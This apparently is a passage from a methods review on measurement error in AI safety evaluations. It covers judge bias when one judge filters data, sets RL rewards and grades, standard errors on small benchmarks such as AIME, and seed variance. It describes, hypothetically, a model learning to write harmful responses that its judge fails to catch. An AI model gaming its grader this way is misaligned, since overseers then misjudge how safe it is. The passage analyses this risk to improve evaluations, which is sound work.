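Suppose two models both respond harmfully 20% of the time, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful responses, that model's measured harmful rate is 22%. If the second model has learned to write harmful responses that are harder to detect, and the judge catches only 70% of them, its measured harmful rate is 18%. The second model then seems four percentage points safer, even though the two models' true rates are equal.

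This error favours RL when the judge also supplied the reward. It also favours SFT on data that the judge filtered, but to a lesser degree. In the ThinkSafe study, Llama-Guard-3 filtered ThinkSafe's data, contributed to GRPO's reward and graded the harmful responses. STAR-1 had no such link to the judge. The filter rejected almost none of the larger models' refusals, so filtering can hardly have taught those models to exploit the judge. GRPO gave models much more opportunity to learn to exploit it.

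Chen and colleagues used a different model for the reward than for the main grader, Llama-Guard-3, and also had GPT-6 and humans grade the Qwen3-8B responses. ThinkSafe was about 11 to 12 points ahead of GRPO with all three graders, so the choice of grader can't explain that gap. The order of closely ranked methods did depend on the grader. STAR-1 scored about two points higher than SafeKey, which trains on the same data with an extra objective, when Llama-Guard-3 graded the responses. SafeKey was slightly ahead with GPT-6, and STAR-1, SafeKey and GRPO were within 0.24 points of one another with human grading.

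The choice of grader also affected scores on mathematics and science. Switching from automatic to human grading raised GRPO's reasoning average from 78.1% to 79.4% and lowered STAR-1's from 78.6% to 78.5%, which put GRPO ahead. These questions have known answers, so the automatic check may have misread some responses. Many reported safety taxes are no larger than GRPO's 1.3-point change.

Researchers can reduce the problem by grading with a model that wasn't used to filter training data or assign rewards. Humans who don't know which method produced each response should also check a sample of every model's responses, because a grader can be accurate on average and still be biased toward one model.

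### Small tests, single responses and single runs

If a model solves half of AIME 2024's 30 problems, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091

or about nine percentage points. This is how much the score would typically vary with a new set of 30 similar problems and one answer to each. Sampling more answers removes only part of the uncertainty. Suppose the model always solves ten of the problems, never solves another ten, and solves the rest half the time. With eight answers per problem, the standard error falls only from 9.1 to 7.7 points, because the choice of problems still matters.

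Comparing two models on the same problems helps more. Suppose one solves 15 and the other 18, a gap of ten points. Treated as separate tests, the gap has a standard error of about 12.8 points. But both models probably solve the easy problems and fail the hardest ones, and those problems reveal nothing about which model is better. If the second model solves four problems that the first misses, and misses one that the first solves, the standard error of the difference is

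√(4 + 1 − (4 − 1)² / 30) / 30 ≈ 0.072

or 7.2 points. The ten-point gap could still easily be chance, but the uncertainty has fallen by almost half.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting these question-by-question differences and their standard errors. Most safety papers publish only averages, so readers can't calculate either. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% smaller than the true values.

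Repeated attempts on the same question can make a result look more precise than it is. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing evaluations, notes that accounting for such repeats can more than triple the standard error. Fu and colleagues' test of human-written jailbreaks used 53,901 attempts on only 159 harmful behaviours. Against the ThinkSafe version of Qwen3-0.6B, 12.8% of attempts succeeded. The standard error would be 0.14 points if every attempt were independent, and 2.6 points if all attempts on the same behaviour had the same result. The true value lies between the two, so OPSA's lead of 2.9 points on this test could be reliable or little more than noise.

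Lee et al. and Chen et al. sampled only one response to each harmful prompt. That is enough to estimate an average rate over hundreds of prompts, but it doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated on a few prompts or spread across many. Suppose one model always responds harmfully to the same 10% of prompts, and another has a 10% chance of doing so on every prompt. With one response per prompt, both have a harmful response rate of about 10%. After ten responses per prompt, the first model has failed at least once on 10% of prompts, and the second on about 65%. If RL makes a model's responses more consistent, single-response tests could miss one of its advantages.

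None of these calculations covers the variation between training runs with different random seeds, and most of the comparisons between SFT and GRPO report one run of each. Liu and colleagues' three SFT runs had a standard deviation of 2.4 points in template loss. If both methods vary that much, reducing the standard error of the difference to one point would take about 12 runs of each. Twelve STAR-1 training runs at 45 minutes each would take nine hours, while 12 GRPO runs as long as Lee and colleagues' would take almost 11 days.
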